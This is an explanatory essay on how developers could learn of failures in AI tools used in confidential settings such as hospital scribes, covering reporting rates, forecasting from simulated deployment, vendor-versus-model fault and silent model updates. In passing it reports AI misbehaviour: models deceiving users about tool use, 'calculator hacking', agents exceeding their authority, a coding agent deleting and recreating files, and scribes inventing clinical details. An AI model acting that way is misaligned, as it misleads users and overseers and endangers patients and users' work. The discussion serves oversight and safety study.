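Many deployers don't know how often their AI fails. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance at health care organisations. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

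The survey was small, and its figures are shares of respondents, not error rates. The most informative figure is the 35% who were unsure, because many respondents' jobs include finding such errors. ECRI also notes that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs.

### Why one hospital can't see the pattern

Suppose a model reverses a patient's denial in one of every 20,000 notes. A hospital that writes 5,000 notes a month will have one such error about every four months. If 200 hospitals of that size use the model, they will have 50 errors a month in total. Suppose staff notice and report 5% of them.

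| | One hospital | 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Notes a month | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors a month | 0.25 | 50 |
| Reports a month | 0.0125, or one in nearly seven years | 2.5 |

If every report reached the developer, it would get about 30 a year from about 28 hospitals. Only about 1% of hospitals would report the error twice in the same year, so almost none would have reason to suspect more than an isolated mistake.

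In practice, the reports go to application vendors first. If ten vendors serve 20 hospitals each, each vendor will hear of the error about three times a year. A vendor could reasonably treat three scattered complaints as unrelated, and then the developer would hear nothing.

Having so few reports also makes it hard for the developer to notice when a model gets worse. If an update doubles the error rate, the developer should expect five reports a month instead of 2.5. But even with no change in the error rate, five or more reports would arrive in about one month in nine. A total of 15 reports over three months would be fairly convincing, since an unchanged model would produce that many only about 1% of the time. By then the model would have made about 300 of these errors.

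If staff reported half of the errors instead of 5%, the developer would expect 25 reports a month, and a jump to 50 would stand out at once. A single report can be enough if it contains a case that engineers can rerun. A low reporting rate therefore matters most when the reports contain little more than "the note was wrong".

### The case that developers don't need these reports

A systemic weakness affects many customers, so a developer shouldn't need to hear from all of them to find it. It may not need to hear from hospitals, because consumers also ask chatbots to summarise medical letters, explain contracts and add up payments. If consumers request a million summaries a day, an error that affects one in 20,000 will occur 50 times a day, as many times as it occurs in the 200 hospitals in a month. Many consumers let the developer use their conversations.

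The best evidence for this argument comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next answer, and had another model check that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

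When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of banned content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the forecast was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Ordinary traffic can therefore reveal some changes better than tests that experts chose for their difficulty.

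Developers can also find many errors without anyone's private data, as shown by the staged consultations in Ontario and the scribe tests by Fox and colleagues, neither of which used real patients. Vendors test their products too. For example, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) describes a method from the London company Tortus AI for checking medical summaries for invented content.

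More reports of known errors might not help much. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patient body Healthwatch England had found the same kind of drug error that staged tests reveal. For developers and vendors, a lack of information about such errors may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a good fix or a strong enough reason to make one.

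A few willing partners could supply much of the rest. Ten hospitals that caught and reported every error would send the developer 2.5 cases a month, the same number as 200 hospitals that each reported 5% of their errors. Doctors already read their notes before signing them, so the partners would mainly need software that saves the corrections. The developer could pay the partners for the extra work and negotiate ten contracts instead of 200.

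#### How far the substitutes go

Consumer traffic is large, but only part of it resembles a hospital's work. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and all API traffic, and Anthropic's 2026 pilot also excluded its business customers. Williams and colleagues also excluded every conversation with an attached file, and a consumer would usually share a long medical record as an attachment. If users had asked for a summary of a medical consultation in 1% of the 1.3 million conversations, there would have been 13,000 such summaries. An error that affects one in 20,000 summaries would have had about an even chance of not appearing among them.

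The method also depends on a model that can recognise a bad answer. The model can often detect from the conversation that a chatbot lied about using a tool, but it can't detect that a summary left out an allergy if the allergy was mentioned only in the consulting room. Developers' alerts on stored business traffic don't catch such omissions either, because they cover misuse and agents that exceed their authority.

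Some forecasts were also badly wrong. Williams and colleagues expected a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, particularly in the tools the model could use. Developers would have even more trouble simulating a hospital's scribe, because they don't have the vendor's software or the patient's record.

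Internal tests can also miss failures simply because they measure something else. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in real use. No standard measure detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's answers fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

Partner hospitals face the fewest of these limits, but ten of them may not resemble the other 190. Hospitals that volunteer probably have better records and more technical staff than most. If the model fails mainly on the terse notes of small clinics, the developer needs a small clinic among its partners.

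### Which failures occur only in confidential work?

A developer can find a failure without confidential data if somebody can invent a realistic example, or if the same task is common among consumers. By that test, the failure involving the overruled case is easy to find, and the one involving the omitted transfer is harder.

| Failure | Could public or invented data reveal it? | What might still be missing |
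|---|---|---|
| A scribe drops "denies" from a short sentence | Yes | How often it happens in real notes |
| A research tool cites an overruled case | Yes, because court decisions are public | The vendor's software, if the fault is there |
| A bank's draft leaves out a transfer | Partly, with invented payments | Realistic examples, because the real reports are secret |
| A tool ignores most of a long patient record | Partly, with an invented record | The repetition, contradictions and abbreviations of a real one |
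| A tool misreads a contract only when several unusual terms occur together | Rarely | Someone who thinks of combining those terms |

The long record is probably the most important of these. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of a generative AI tool built into a hospital's record system. Doctors found it easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patients' records. A tester using a two-page invented record might never see the tool ignore anything, because it could read both pages. The low scores on BRIDGE, the benchmark based on real clinical text, also suggest that real records reveal weaknesses that invented ones can miss.

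These examples suggest that confidential work mainly adds length, disorder and unusual combinations to tasks developers can otherwise test. Nobody appears to have measured how many systemic weaknesses depend on these features. A developer and a vendor could find out by collecting 100 confirmed model failures from hospitals and checking how many the developer had already found by other means. Field reports would add little if the developer had already found 95 of them, but much more if it had found only 40.

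The vendor could also run OpenAI's forecasting method on its own customers' records, if its contracts allowed it. Before any hospital relied on a new model, the vendor would give it last month's consultations and compare its drafts with the notes that doctors had corrected and signed. The vendor would need to send the developer only the error rates.

### Has a deployer's report ever changed a model?

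The clearest public example of business customers influencing a model is from April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes an internal evaluation based on which instructions mattered most to the companies and programmers who build on its models. These included keeping to a set format, avoiding a forbidden phrase, and admitting when the answer isn't available. GPT-4.1 scored 49% on the hard questions, compared with 29% for the earlier GPT-4o.

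Companies that handle confidential documents tested GPT-4.1 before its release. Thomson Reuters found that it improved the accuracy of its legal AI assistant, CoCounsel, in reviewing multiple documents by 17% compared with GPT-4o. The tax research company Blue J and the investment firm Carlyle also reported better results on their own tests. These companies could tell OpenAI how the model performed without publishing their documents. But OpenAI's announcement was meant to promote the model and doesn't link any change in GPT-4.1 to a particular failure these companies found.

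OpenAI has also planned a change to its models because of individual reports. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how the company investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through every system, including the hardware that ran it, and was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day.

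OpenAI's engineers found several small faults but no single large one. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some reports also described the model deleting a file and creating it again after failing to edit it, which could lose the user's work if something interrupted the process. OpenAI decided to limit this behaviour in the product and to train future models not to do it. The engineers could find such small faults because they had the whole conversation. A hospital with zero data retention would have to supply the conversation itself.

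There seems to be no published case of a hospital, bank or law firm reporting a confidential failure and the developer then changing its model. Developers may have made such changes privately, since neither side has much reason to announce them. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers disclose little about what they do with feedback in general. A hospital deciding whether to spend staff time on a report therefore has almost no evidence that the report would lead to a fix.

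OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that API customers can choose to share feedback and evaluation data with the company. A law firm with a set of invented test questions could offer them to OpenAI this way.

### Is the fault in the model or the product?

Many failures that users blame on a model have another cause. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people adapting or running open-source language models. Most came from setting up and configuring the surrounding software, not from flaws in the models. The share is probably different for hospitals that buy a finished product, since the people in the study ran the models themselves. But a developer that receives a vague complaint still has good reason to suspect the vendor's software first.

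The vendor may suspect that the model is at fault. Pratt and Tanjaya call this "finger-pointing" and trace it to the lack of agreed responsibilities. A hospital can't settle the argument because it sees neither the vendor's instructions to the model nor the model's raw response.

The Claude Code faults show how hard it can be to tell whether the model or the product is at fault, even when one company makes both. One test is to send the same request straight to the model and see whether the error recurs. This test would have wrongly implicated the model in the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, because each request from Claude Code instructed the API to discard the earlier reasoning. To find the fault, an engineer had to know what the request should have contained.

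A scribe's vendor could easily make similar changes. It might reduce the model's reasoning to save money, or ask for notes of no more than 100 words. The word limit could make the scribe leave out denials, which would look to the hospital like a weakness in the model. The vendor should therefore rerun the case before reporting it to the developer, removing its recent changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its instructions.

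### When a model changes without notice

An old report is hard to check if the model has changed since. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about changes to models already in use. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a name that always refers to the same version. Developers also offer general names that they switch to newer versions. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine developers published a list of the version behind each general name.

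None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary access, so their results measure what developers disclose, not how often they secretly change their models. One person did the scoring.

Suppose a hospital reports in March that its AI scribe recorded a patient's "no" as a "yes", and the vendor reruns the case 20 times in May without an error. The developer may have fixed the fault, or the general model name the vendor uses may now point to a different model that happens to handle this case. The fault may also still be there, since a fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

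The developer is better placed than the vendor because it has a record of its own releases. It still needs to know which version and service the hospital was using, since the same model can behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days, so a hospital could have reported a failure in a model that Anthropic's direct customers could no longer use.

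A model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to 56.5 hours in August 2025 when Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests. Anthropic had changed the software that runs the model without changing the version number. A hospital's report from those days would have named the right version, but an engineer testing that version a week later would probably have found nothing wrong.

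Vendors could run the same test cases every day to detect such changes, but they should read their contracts first. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on using their models to compete with them. A scribe vendor that only tests its own product is an unlikely target for these clauses, though a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing the results.

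A vendor can make its reports easier to check by saving the exact version name, the host, the time and the settings with every note. Developers could help by keeping old versions available for testing. The hosting company Replicate already does something similar. It labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and lets customers run old versions. If the scribe's model had such a code, the vendor could rerun the hospital's March case in May on the exact version that failed.
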